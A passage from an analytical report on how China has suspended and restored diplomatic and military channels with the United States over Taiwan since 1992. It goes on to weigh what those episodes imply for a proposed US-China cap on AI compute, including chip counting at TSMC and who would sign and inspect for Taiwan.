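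Beijing also values these talks less. It objects to American patrols near its coast, and rules that make the patrols safer also make them easier to continue. The Pentagon concluded that China treats military channels as "a tool to punish or reward the United States", and does not value them for the stability they bring. The Pentagon is not neutral, but the Chinese defence ministry's own statements support this conclusion. The Washington Times (2023) reported that China was still rebuffing Admiral John Aquilino, then the American commander in the Pacific, in late October, while a Chinese spokesman said that the content of exchanges mattered more than the rank of the participants.

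Xi agreed to reopen the military channels at Woodside on 15 November 2023. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Charles Brown, spoke to his counterpart, General Liu Zhenli, in December. The policy talks took place at the Pentagon on 8 and 9 January 2024, for the first time since September 2021, according to the US Department of Defense (2024). US Indo-Pacific Command's *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command representatives meet with Chinese counterparts* (2024) reports that naval and air officers met in Honolulu on 3 and 4 April for their first maritime talks since December 2021. The policy and maritime talks resumed 17 and 20 months after Beijing cancelled them on 5 August 2022. Each had gone more than two years without a meeting, because neither had yet taken place in 2022 when Beijing cancelled them.

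The commanders' call took longest. Admiral Samuel Paparo, Aquilino's successor, spoke to General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theater Command by video on 9 September 2024, 25 months after the announcement and ten months after Woodside. Bloomberg's *Chinese, US Military Chiefs for South China Sea Hold Call* (2024) called it the first conversation since Beijing suspended such talks in 2022. But The Maritime Executive's *U.S. and Chinese Military Leaders Meet to Defuse S. China Sea Tensions* said the two commands had never spoken directly before, and the Chinese authorities also described it as a first, according to Taipei Times (2024). The Chinese wording of 2022 supports the second account, since the ministry had cancelled the arranging of a call. If so, Beijing spent the 25 months holding back a new channel rather than interrupting an existing one.

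The United States is not known to have made any concession on Taiwan or arms sales as channels reopened. The return of some channels also did not protect others. Between the Honolulu meeting and the commanders' call, Beijing halted the nuclear arms control talks in response to US arms sales to Taiwan.

### Counternarcotics

Cooperation on drugs had once produced results. In 2019 Chinese and American police ran joint investigations that led to the conviction of fentanyl traffickers, according to the German Marshall Fund's *China's Role in the US Fentanyl Crisis*. In May of that year China placed the whole class of fentanyl-type drugs under legal control. Chinese sellers then switched to shipping the ingredients to Mexico, where criminal groups made the drug.

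Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies illegal economies at the Brookings Institution in Washington, has written the most detailed account of what happened next. She argued to Congress in April 2024, in Brookings' *The limits of renewed US-China counternarcotics cooperation* (2024), that Beijing ranks drug cooperation below strategy and uses it to get other things. Beijing had expected the 2019 controls to bring lower tariffs from Trump and then milder competition from Biden, but it got neither. Its interest faded from 2020, and by the end of 2021 it no longer wanted meaningful cooperation. On this account, Pelosi's visit gave Beijing an occasion to announce a suspension that had largely happened already.

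In Brookings' *The fentanyl pipeline and China's role in the US opioid crisis*, Felbab-Brown described the 2022 halt as China's "standard script", in which Beijing offers police cooperation to countries with which it has, or wants, good relations and withholds it from the rest. She also says that Beijing deliberately neglected to act against drug networks inside China for about a year and a half after the announcement. This is a stronger charge than stopping joint work, and it is harder to prove because China has a huge chemical industry, many of the ingredients have legal uses, and officials who merely disliked policing the industry would have behaved in much the same way.

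In 2023 Washington worked to make China's lack of cooperation on drugs embarrassing. In July it launched a global coalition against synthetic drugs, which nearly 100 countries joined and China did not. In September it put China on its annual list of major drug-producing and transit countries. American prosecutors charged Chinese companies that had knowingly supplied Mexican cartels, and the State Department refused visas to some Chinese officials and executives. Felbab-Brown thinks these measures helped, because Beijing prides itself on being tough on drugs. Yet in an earlier Brookings paper, *China's role in the fentanyl crisis*, she had doubted that punishment would move Beijing unless the whole relationship warmed. The two views are largely compatible, since Beijing wanted a calmer relationship by late 2023 for several reasons, including a slowing economy, and the pressure made drugs an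 attractive place to start.

In the weeks before the Woodside summit, China's narcotics commission warned pharmaceutical companies that it was now monitoring exports of ingredients for illicit drugs. Biden and Xi announced the restart at the summit, 15 months after the suspension. A joint working group first met in Beijing on 30 January 2024, nearly 18 months after the suspension. China promised to control exports of pill presses and help trace laundered money, after refusing for years to cooperate on either.

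This time Beijing got something specific for resuming cooperation. In 2020 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese police ministry's Institute of Forensic Science on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that cut it off from most American suppliers, citing its part in abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. In 2022 Qin Gang, then China's ambassador, called it "shocking" that Washington would sanction the institute while asking for help with fentanyl, according to FBC News' *Biden removes sanctions from Chinese institute in push for fentanyl help* (2023). The Commerce Department took the institute off the list on 16 November 2023, one day after the summit.

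Accounts of the exchange differed. *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation* (Ching 2023) quoted the American explanation that the listing had been "a barrier to achieving cooperation". The headline of a Global Times article, *US removes Chinese institutions from 'Entity List' over narcotics* (Yu 2023), presented the removal as Washington correcting its errors. Republicans in Congress called it a trade and objected to it, and Felbab-Brown also says Washington acted "in return" for Chinese steps. Beijing has a point about substance, since the institute's listing also covered the address of the national narcotics laboratory. But Washington had listed the institute over Xinjiang, which Beijing also counts among its core interests. China suspended drug cooperation over Taiwan and restored it after winning a concession on Xinjiang.

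Once Beijing has suspended a channel that Washington wants, it can demand a concession for reopening it, even one unrelated to the original dispute. This is hostage risk, the danger that one side suspends an agreement, or threatens to, in order to gain something in a dispute outside it. It should worry anyone designing a compute cap more than the suspension itself.

Felbab-Brown warned in 2024 that a new crisis could end drug cooperation again. So far, cooperation has survived a serious crisis, the fentanyl tariffs of 2025. Beijing said the tariffs had "dealt a heavy blow" to joint work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer*. Inkstick reported that American and Chinese officials met in Colorado in February 2026 to discuss drug intelligence.

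### Costs and results

Nobody has measured how much the suspensions harmed the United States. Fatal overdoses barely changed, from 106,699 in 2021 to an estimated 107,477 in 2022, but they are a misleading measure. Felbab-Brown advises against judging Chinese cooperation by such figures because cartels keep stocks, can buy ingredients in other countries, and take months or years to feel a shortage. At sea and in the air, the danger was an accident that the two sides could not defuse by talking. The Pentagon has documented more than 180 risky encounters with Chinese forces, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*, and it is impossible to know how many of them regular talks would have prevented. Climate negotiators lost about a year of talks, which might or might not have produced results.

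The suspensions hurt Beijing less, and little of the harm came quickly. It risked the same accidents, and its reputation suffered at climate conferences and in the fight against drugs. But it lost no income on 5 August 2022, because none of the eight channels paid it anything. Legal assistance was probably the most useful channel to Beijing, which has long wanted the United States to send back officials and businessmen accused of corruption. In the other fields Washington was usually the side asking for help, which is presumably why Beijing picked them. This is also the main difference from the example bargain, under which China would lose $2 billion for every month it stayed out.

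The suspensions had little visible effect on American conduct on Taiwan. On 2 September 2022, four weeks after the announcement, the State Department approved about $1.1 billion in arms for the island, and Beijing was still complaining about American policy on Taiwan a year later. The one possible effect is that McCarthy met Tsai in California rather than Taipei, which spared Beijing a second Speaker's visit in under a year. If fear of the Chinese response influenced that choice, the missiles fired over the island seem a likelier cause than the cancellation of talks on issues such as methane.

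The suspensions did help Beijing in negotiations. Most of what Biden obtained at the Woodside summit, including the military talks and counternarcotics cooperation, restored arrangements that had existed in some form before August 2022. By withdrawing them, Beijing had created concessions that it could later make without giving up much. The summit also produced the agreement to hold AI talks, which took place in Geneva the following May, so the first official channel on AI began as part of the same effort to repair relations.

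The table gives the number of months since 5 August 2022, to the nearest whole month. Climate and counternarcotics have two rows each because leaders agreed to resume work, or envoys resumed talking, well before the working groups were running.

| Channel | Returned | Months | What Beijing received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, formal talks | 16 November 2022, at COP27 | 3 | No specific concession; a summit in Bali |
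| Climate, working group | 14 November 2023, in the Sunnylands statement | 15 | No specific concession; senior American visits and a second summit |
| Counternarcotics, agreement to resume | 15 November 2023, at Woodside | 15 | Police forensic institute taken off the Entity List |
| Counternarcotics, working group | 30 January 2024 | 18 | Covered by the same concession |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | 8 January 2024 | 17 | No known concession |
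| Military maritime talks | 3 April 2024 | 20 | No known concession |
| Theatre commanders' call | 9 September 2024 | 25 | No known concession; possibly the first such call ever |

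## Suspensions over Taiwan before August 2022 and since

The eight measures of August 2022 did not include arms control, but the two governments were holding no regular talks on the subject at the time, so there was little to suspend. Beijing had broken off arms control talks over Taiwan as early as 1992, and it did so again in 2024. These two episodes are the closest precedents for a compute cap, which would also be a form of arms control. They are imperfect precedents because both times China withdrew from talks, not from limits it had already accepted.

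### The F-16 sale of 1992

After the Gulf War of 1991, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all big arms exporters, began talks on sending fewer weapons to the Middle East. On 2 September 1992, President George H. W. Bush, who was running for re-election, announced that he would sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, a deal worth up to $6 billion. Washington had promised in a 1982 communiqué to reduce its arms sales to the island gradually. Liu Huaqiu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, demanded that Bush revoke the decision and said that until he did, China "would find it difficult to stay" in the five-power talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China May Skip Arms Talks Over Taiwan Jet Deal*.

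About two weeks later China told Washington that it would not attend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China to Skip U.N. Talks on Mideast Arms*. The next round had no date yet, so China gave up nothing that month by staying away. It also stayed in separate multilateral talks on arms control in the Middle East, which opened the same day.

Bush did not revoke the sale. By November American diplomats were asking Britain, France and Russia what to do next, had scheduled no further meeting, and hoped China would reconsider, according to *State Department Report, November 18* (1992). The five never resumed the talks. An agreement among exporters makes little sense once a big exporter has left, and a cap between two countries would make no sense if either left.

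The State Department also said that November that China was still meeting its commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and following the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement to restrict missile exports. By Washington's account, Beijing had left the talks without breaking its existing commitments. That assessment may have been too generous. In August 1993 Washington imposed sanctions over Chinese sales of missile technology to Pakistan, and some American analysts suspected that Beijing had gone ahead with the sales partly in retaliation for the F-16s. Beijing denied breaking its word. If the analysts were right, these sales were an unannounced part of China's response, and a larger one than leaving the talks.

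### Lee Teng-hui's visa and the Belgrade bombing

In May 1995 the Clinton administration gave Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa to visit Cornell, his old university. The commander of China's air force, who was touring the United States, went home five days early in protest. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), a chronology for the US Congress, lists no further Chinese military visitor until 31 August, when a general flew to Hawaii. By then China had fired missiles into the East China Sea.

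China fired more missiles into the sea near Taiwan's two main ports in March 1996, and Washington sent two aircraft carriers. At the same time, an American assistant secretary of defense was in China, where he signed a memorandum on cooperation in military medicine. The crisis was the most dangerous over Taiwan in decades, yet this military channel stayed open. Beijing's decisions to suspend cooperation evidently depend on more than how angry it is.

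China's longest list of suspensions before 2022 followed the American bombing of its embassy in Belgrade, not a dispute over Taiwan. American aircraft hit the embassy on 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had mistaken the building for a military supply office. Three days later Beijing suspended high-level military exchanges and the dialogue on human rights, and postponed consultations on non-proliferation, arms control and international security, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*. It also stopped American warships from visiting Hong Kong. An American official complained, in a statement reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute, that Beijing had put on hold the talks about its own entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). Beijing has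 therefore been willing, at least once, to interrupt a negotiation it badly wanted to finish.

The same official warned that anyone in Beijing who hoped to use the crisis to win American concessions on WTO terms, human rights, Tibet or non-proliferation was "dangerously mistaken". Concern about hostage risk evidently long predates the fentanyl dispute.

China had demanded an official apology, a full investigation, publication of its results, and severe punishment of those responsible. President Clinton apologised several times. In June his envoy presented a report blaming errors in several parts of the US government, but Beijing rejected it as unconvincing. Washington then agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and wounded and, in December, $28 million for the building. American warships were back in Hong Kong by September, and the two governments signed a deal on WTO entry in November.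 Senior defence talks resumed in January 2000, after eight months. The arms control talks that Washington wanted recovered much more slowly than the talks China wanted. In April 2000 the two sides were still discussing only multilateral questions, and only when China saw an advantage in it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China Quietly Rekindle Key Discussions*.

The freeze that followed the 2010 arms package for Taiwan lasted about eight months, as did the one after the Belgrade bombing, even though the Taiwan dispute could not be settled in the same way. An apology and compensation could settle much of the Belgrade dispute, but Washington does not regard its arms sales to Taiwan as a mistake, and it paid nothing to end the 2010 freeze.

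The United States has also cut military contacts with China. It suspended them after the Tiananmen killings of 1989 and did not renew them until November 1993. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane, and China held the crew for 11 days. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld then reduced contacts, and the senior defence talks did not resume until late 2002.

### The arms packages of 2008 and 2010

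In November 2007 Beijing refused to let the American aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk into Hong Kong for a planned Thanksgiving visit. Glaser (2009), in *Ties Solid for Transition, but Challenges Lurk*, attributed the refusal to an arms sale to Taiwan and to the medal Congress had just given the Dalai Lama. The foreign ministry reversed the decision within a day, but too late for the ships to turn round. At about the same time China turned away two American minesweepers seeking shelter from a storm. Glaser thought Beijing had learned from the episode, because it kept Hong Kong open to American warships during the much bigger dispute a year later.

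That dispute began on 3 October 2008, when President George W. Bush notified Congress of a $6.5 billion arms package for Taiwan that included Patriot missiles and Apache helicopters. Beijing called off a visit to Washington by General Xu Caihou, one of its most senior officers, and a visit to China by the US Army's chief of staff, George Casey. It also postponed talks on non-proliferation between the foreign ministry and the State Department. The Arms Control Association's *Long-Delayed Arms Sales to Taiwan Announced* reports that Beijing also barred American warships from Chinese ports. This is consistent with Glaser's account only if the ban covered the mainland alone, since an American destroyer docked in Hong Kong on 9 October.

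Economic diplomacy continued as usual. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson led a large delegation to Beijing in early December, during the financial crisis, and the two sides agreed to provide another $20 billion in trade finance for developing countries. Dai Bingguo spent a week in the United States later that month and warned his hosts against further arms sales, but did not cancel anything.

Accounts differ on when the military freeze ended. Glaser dates the end to mid-December 2008, a little over two months after the sale, when a Pentagon official, David Sedney, held talks in Beijing. According to Kan, Sedney went there to restart the exchanges and failed, then succeeded on a second trip on 27 and 28 February 2009. Kan's date seems better, since even Glaser reports that the Chinese side used the December meeting to tell Sedney to "remove the obstacles". By Kan's date, the freeze lasted nearly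 five months. Casey did not make his trip until August 2009, and Xu not until October.

The United States withdrew nothing from the package. Chinese officers kept raising the same obstacles at their meetings: the arms sales, American reconnaissance near China's coast, a law that restricts what the Pentagon may show Chinese visitors, and the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese forces. General Casey told them it was hard to build a relationship if they always began by blaming the United States.

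On 29 January 2010 the Obama administration announced another arms package for Taiwan, worth $6.4 billion. According to Bayron (2010), in *China Suspends Military Exchanges with US*, Beijing said it would suspend military exchanges and security talks, and Vice Foreign Minister He Yafei warned the American ambassador that cooperation on international and regional problems could also suffer. In *China*, Paal (2010), formerly Washington's unofficial representative in Taipei, observed that this response was narrower than the one in 2008, since Beijing had cancelled the exchanges already scheduled but had not ruled out others. He suggested two reasons. A senior Chinese general had publicly urged the government to keep the exchanges China valued and cancel the ones the Americans valued. And by cancelling everything in 2008, Beijing had lost control of the restart, which hurt it more than it liked.

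The cancelled meetings included vice-ministerial talks on strategic security, arms control and non-proliferation. Beijing also officially threatened, for the first time, to punish American companies involved in the sale, though Boeing had already suffered for earlier sales.

China did little to carry out He Yafei's warning about other cooperation. That winter Washington most wanted Beijing's support for UN sanctions on Iran, and Paal thought the administration had delayed the arms package in the hope of getting it. Paal believed the administration gave up waiting after China sent a junior diplomat to a meeting of foreign ministers on Iran on 17 January. China voted for the sanctions anyway in June, less than five months after the sale. Beijing had its own reasons for its policy on Iran, and the arms package did not outweigh them.

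Military contacts resumed in stages, with working-level talks in Beijing in late September 2010, maritime talks in October and the senior defence talks in December. Defense Secretary Robert Gates visited in January 2011, a few days before President Hu Jintao's state visit to Washington. Kan records that China invited Gates partly to improve the atmosphere for Hu's visit. Beijing did something similar before the Woodside summit in 2023. China seems to reopen channels more reliably when its leader wants a summit to go well than when the United States makes a concession.

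### Two rounds of nuclear talks, fifteen years apart

The precedent nearest to a compute cap is a pair of talks on nuclear weapons, each of which stopped after one round.

American and Chinese experts held their first talks on nuclear strategy in Washington in April 2008, two years after Presidents Bush and Hu had agreed to discuss the subject. In August 2010 the Pentagon told Congress that China had still not agreed to a second round. The October 2008 arms sale to Taiwan could explain part of the gap, but the nuclear talks did not resume when military exchanges did in February 2009. Gates raised the matter with General Xu in October 2009 and proposed a wider strategic dialogue in January 2011, which the Chinese side promised to study. A new Strategic Security Dialogue began that May and covered cyber attacks and disputes at sea.

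Kan's explanation, which has little to do with Taiwan, is that Chinese officers apparently believed their deterrent, far smaller than the American one, relied partly on uncertainty, so they wanted Washington to know as little as possible. Chen Zhou, a researcher at a Chinese military academy, made a related point to an army newspaper in 2011, saying that Western armed forces saw openness as the basis for trust, while China's thought trust had to come first. A Chinese government that still thinks this way would find it hard to admit inspectors to its data centres, even when the Taiwan Strait was calm.

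China and the United States held formal talks on nuclear arms control on 6 November 2023, their first in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. In July 2024, Beijing announced that it was putting off the next round and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

The dates do not fit this explanation very well. In January 2024 a White House official was already urging Beijing to respond to American ideas for reducing nuclear risks, according to AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). Washington approved four arms packages between the talks and the announcement, three of them after the official's appeal. Beijing had let the talks lapse, or at least had been in no hurry to continue them, before it blamed the arms sales. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms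 Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, also doubts that Taiwan was the whole reason. He points to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. China's smaller arsenal gave it another motive. The Pentagon credited China with a little over 500 warheads in 2023 and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, while the United States had about 3,700. China has long argued that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first.

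The Biden administration wanted to keep nuclear issues separate from all other disputes, which it called "compartmentalization". The State Department accused China of following Russia's example, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). In February 2023, Russia had suspended its participation in the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, citing American support for Ukraine. That treaty was in force and set numerical limits, so in that respect Russia's suspension is a closer precedent for a compute cap than any of China's.

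Nobody has reported a second round of talks since. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin mentioned reducing nuclear risks in a joint statement in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to The Korea Times, but a mention falls far short of a negotiation.

The nuclear talks suggest that an arms sale can give Beijing a respectable reason to drop a channel it never valued. A compute cap that China was glad to have might survive arms sales like those that ended the nuclear talks. But if China came to regret the cap, it would have a ready excuse to leave, because Washington sells arms to Taiwan nearly every year.

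In November 2024, four months after the nuclear announcement, the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Lloyd Austin at a conference in Laos. Beijing cited Washington's approval a few weeks earlier of nearly $2 billion in radars and air defence systems for Taiwan. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) reported that a senior American defence official doubted this was the real reason, recalling that Beijing had previously blamed sanctions, a balloon and Pelosi for not talking. Xi had met Biden in Peru the same week, and Biden told him there that the two militaries were in regular contact. Dong next spoke to an American defence secretary in September 2025, after Washington had changed presidents. That was Pete Hegseth, whom he met in Malaysia that autumn.

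### Elbridge Colby's visit

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced an $11.1 billion arms package for Taiwan, the largest ever. Beijing imposed sanctions on 20 American defence companies and ten executives, and its forces held a big exercise around the island in the last days of the month. It also called off discussions about a visit to China by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, according to the Indian newspaper Mint, summarising Financial Times reports. Calling off those discussions was a mild response in the military channel for a package of this size. In 2008 China suspended all military exchanges with the United States for nearly five months over a package a little over half as large.

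By May 2026 the two sides were again discussing a visit, this time for the summer. China indicated that it could not approve the trip until Washington decided on the next package, worth $14 billion, which Trump was holding back. The previous week China had received Hegseth, who came to Beijing with Trump and was the first American defence secretary to visit since 2018.

Withholding the visit was different from everything Beijing had done since 1992, because it came before the arms sale. The suspensions that followed the 2008 and 2010 sales could only punish Washington. In May 2026 Washington had not yet decided on the sale, so Beijing could hope to influence the decision. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute expected it to use any visit by Colby or Hegseth as leverage to delay, divide or shrink the package. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA specialist on China, thought Beijing knew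 that Trump would not end arms sales and mainly wanted no big announcement before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Wilder's reading fits events better so far, since Xi made the visit and it went smoothly. But the two readings are compatible, because delaying the package would also be a concession.

Colby could have used the postponed trip to open discussions on military uses of AI and on crisis communications, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser told the Financial Times, according to Mint. Beijing was willing to put off those discussions while it pressed for a delay in arms sales. In early December 2026, months after the planned date, Washington was still preparing visits by Colby and Hegseth.

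The rest of the military channel meanwhile improved. In September 2026 General Yang Zhibin, whose Eastern Theater Command would lead any attack on Taiwan, met Admiral Paparo in Canada. The meeting ended a two-year freeze in talks between commanders, according to The Korea Times. The commanders' previous call, in September 2024, had taken 25 months to arrange, and they then went almost as long without talking again. Defence officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications. Naval and air officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. The two militaries were also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, which this time was delayed partly because officials in Washington disagreed about it. Beijing was holding back one visit while allowing several meetings, which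 is roughly what the Chinese general had recommended in 2010.

### The trade truce

Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. The United States cut tariffs and postponed some export restrictions, and China suspended its new controls on rare earths, the metals that American factories need for magnets and many weapons. Seven weeks later, the United States announced the record arms package for Taiwan. China sanctioned the arms makers and sent forces to surround the island, but it kept to the truce.

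The truce also outlasted the quarrel over Colby's visit. In September 2026 the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They had also set up a Board of Trade to manage commerce between them, which held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November. Three days later Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Chinese account of Trump and Xi's meeting on 19 November did not mention chips.

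Of all the arrangements between the two countries, the truce most resembles an agreement that benefits China, and it has survived a record arms sale, a military exercise and a dispute over chips. Beijing had good reason to keep it, because ending it would have brought back American tariffs. But the truce is barely a year old, and Trump plainly wanted a good relationship with Xi. Washington was also holding back the next big arms package, so nobody knows how the truce would have fared after two record sales within a few months.

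Beijing has used trade to punish countries over Taiwan when they were less able to retaliate than the United States. On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which under Japanese law would allow its forces to fight. Beijing demanded that she retract the remark, and she refused. It then advised its citizens not to travel to Japan, stopped imports of Japanese seafood that it had only just begun to readmit, and called off a meeting of culture ministers. In January 2026 it banned exports to Japan of goods that could strengthen the Japanese armed forces. Beijing took these steps over an answer to a question in parliament, without any arms sale or visit to Taipei. In 2021 it had likewise blocked goods from Lithuania after Taiwan opened an office there under its own name. Beijing is clearly willing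 to punish trade partners over Taiwan, so its truce with the United States has probably survived because Washington could retaliate.

### Protests without suspensions

Any list of suspensions makes Beijing look more consistent than it is, because meetings that go ahead usually don't make the news. Beijing protests against every American arms sale to Taiwan but often suspends nothing. In April 2000 the commander of the Chinese navy toured the United States while American and Taiwanese officials held their annual arms talks in Washington. When the Obama administration approved $1.8 billion in arms in December 2015, Beijing threatened the companies involved but is not known to have suspended any talks. In August 2019 the first Trump administration approved 66 new F-16s for $8 billion, a larger package than those of 2008 and 2010. Beijing again threatened the companies, but the two countries'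 defence ministers met in Bangkok three months later. The defence policy talks in January 2024 and the maritime talks that April went ahead despite the arms packages of December 2023 and February 2024.

The size of a sale therefore does not predict China's response. China ended the nuclear talks over four packages worth about $1 billion in total, but ended no cooperation over one worth $8 billion. The state of the relationship and whether Beijing wants to keep the channel seem to matter more.

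The table lists the main episodes, including some in which Beijing suspended nothing. Where channels resumed at different times, it gives the time for each.

| Trigger | What Beijing stopped | How long | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 F-16s for Taiwan, September 1992 | Five-power talks on arms for the Middle East | Never resumed | Beijing demanded that Washington reverse the sale; it did not |
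| US visa for Lee Teng-hui, May 1995 | Air force commander's visit, then other military visits | About 3 months | None announced |
| Bombing of the Belgrade embassy, May 1999 (not about Taiwan) | Military exchanges; arms control, human rights and WTO talks; Hong Kong port calls | Port calls 4 months; WTO deal 6; defence talks 8; arms control more than 11 | American apologies and $32.5 million in compensation |
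| US-Taiwan arms talks, April 2000 | Nothing | | |
| Arms sale and medal for the Dalai Lama, November 2007 | Hong Kong port call by the Kitty Hawk | 1 day | None; Beijing reversed itself |
| $6.5 billion arms package, October 2008 | Military exchanges; non-proliferation talks | Military talks nearly 5 months | No known concession |
| $6.4 billion arms package, January 2010 | Scheduled military exchanges; vice-ministerial arms control talks | Working-level military talks 8 months; senior defence talks 10 | No known concession |
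| $1.8 billion arms package, December 2015 | Nothing known; threats against companies | | |
| $8 billion F-16 sale, August 2019 | Nothing known; threats against companies | | |
| Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | Eight channels | 3 to 25 months | One concession, on the police forensic institute |
| Arms packages, December 2023 and February 2024 | Nothing at the time | | |
| Four arms packages, cited in July 2024 | Nuclear arms control talks | More than 28 months; no return reported | Beijing asked for respect for its core interests and the "necessary conditions" |
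| Nearly $2 billion in arms, October 2024 | Defence ministers' meeting | 10 months until their next call | No known concession |
| $11.1 billion arms package, December 2025 | Discussions about Colby's visit; the trade truce continued | Under discussion again by May 2026 | No known concession |
| Pending $14 billion arms package, May 2026 | Approval of Colby's visit; the trade truce continued | No visit reported by early December 2026 | Beijing wanted a decision on the package first |

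## How Taiwan enters a compute bargain directly

A compute cap would involve Taiwan directly because most of the chips it counted would be made there, whereas the climate and drug talks that Beijing stopped in August 2022 had nothing to do with the island. Beijing could also object to the cap, or to American chip controls alongside it, without mentioning Taiwan, since Xi's red lines include China's right to development. Washington has already held back weapons for Taipei while negotiating with Beijing on other subjects.

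### The factories

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips and order them from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose most advanced factories are in Taiwan. Taiwan produces nearly all of the most advanced chips for Nvidia, Apple and others, according to a November 2026 report from the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

A 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, found that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity in 2019 for processors more advanced than the 10-nanometre generation. That is the figure people usually quote, but the category now includes chips several generations old, and a 2024 update found that Taiwan had 69 percent in 2022 and South Korea had the rest. For the AI chips that a cap would count, around 90 percent is still a reasonable working figure, because TSMC makes nearly all the leading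 American designs. It makes some of them in Arizona, but when Nvidia showed its first Blackwell wafer from there in October 2025, the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

A government can hide a data centre, so anyone checking a cap would want to know how many chips exist. TSMC makes processors on wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimetres across, and one wafer holds about 60 processors the size of Nvidia's H100. Factories move wafers in sealed boxes of 25, light enough for one person to carry. One box can hold about 1,500 processors, some of them defective, which is more than 90 times the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues proposed. Inspectors would compare how many wafers TSMC started, how many processors it finished, how many the packaging plants received and how many Nvidia sold. If the figures did not match, they would know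 at which step chips had gone missing.

Chips have already reached a barred buyer at least once. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a processor made by TSMC in an AI product from Huawei, the Chinese technology company that American rules had barred TSMC from supplying since 2020. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip design firm whose order matched the processor. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. An inspector trying to find out how many such processors Huawei had obtained would have to start with TSMC's records.

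China also makes AI chips, mainly at a company called SMIC, and a cap would require records of those chips too. Beijing could order SMIC to disclose them, but neither Beijing nor Washington governs TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

Washington has some power over TSMC because the company depends on American equipment and customers. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that tightened controls on chip factories and packaging companies, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers then suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, but that claim needs confirmation.

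In principle, Washington could use the same power to collect TSMC's production figures and pass them to whatever body ran the cap, and Taiwan would not have to sign anything. Beijing would object to having to trust figures collected by its main competitor, and to accepting American authority over factories on what it considers Chinese soil. Its foreign ministry already denounces the November rule as "long-arm jurisdiction".

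### Who signs for Taiwan

Beijing claims to govern all of China, including Taiwan, so in its view it could sign for Taiwan's factories as well as those on the mainland. But it cannot give inspectors access to Taiwan's factories, and Taipei would ignore its signature. Washington has never endorsed Beijing's claim to the island and would not want to do so in a treaty on chips. If Taiwan signed for itself, either as Taiwan or under its official name, the Republic of China, Beijing would be dealing with it as a state, which only about a dozen countries do.

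The inspectors' nationality would be nearly as awkward. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said in November 2026 that China was "very aggressive" in stealing technology to get around export controls, NDTV reported. His government is unlikely to want Chinese officials inspecting TSMC.

Governments have faced this problem before, with nuclear inspections and with trade, and found a formula each time.

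In October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons, recognised Beijing in December. Three days earlier, the agency had signed an agreement with Taipei and Washington to inspect the nuclear material that the United States supplied to the island. It kept inspecting after recognising Beijing. The agency calls the island "Taiwan, China" in its reports and describes its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental. Beijing joined the IAEA in 1984 and has tolerated the arrangement since.

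The inspections mattered because Taiwan was working towards a nuclear bomb. In the 1970s inspectors raised questions about a research institute with military links, and Washington pressed Taipei to stop, but some of the work continued. In January 1988 the institute's deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, who had been informing for the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taipei shut down the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium.

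So international inspectors can work for decades in a place whose government most of the world does not recognise. But stopping the programme also took an informer and American pressure, and the pressure worked because Taiwan relied on the United States for nuclear fuel and arms. Washington would probably be the enforcer under a compute cap too, but this time it would have a conflict of interest. Washington had no use for a Taiwanese bomb, whereas extra chips from TSMC could end up in American data centres.

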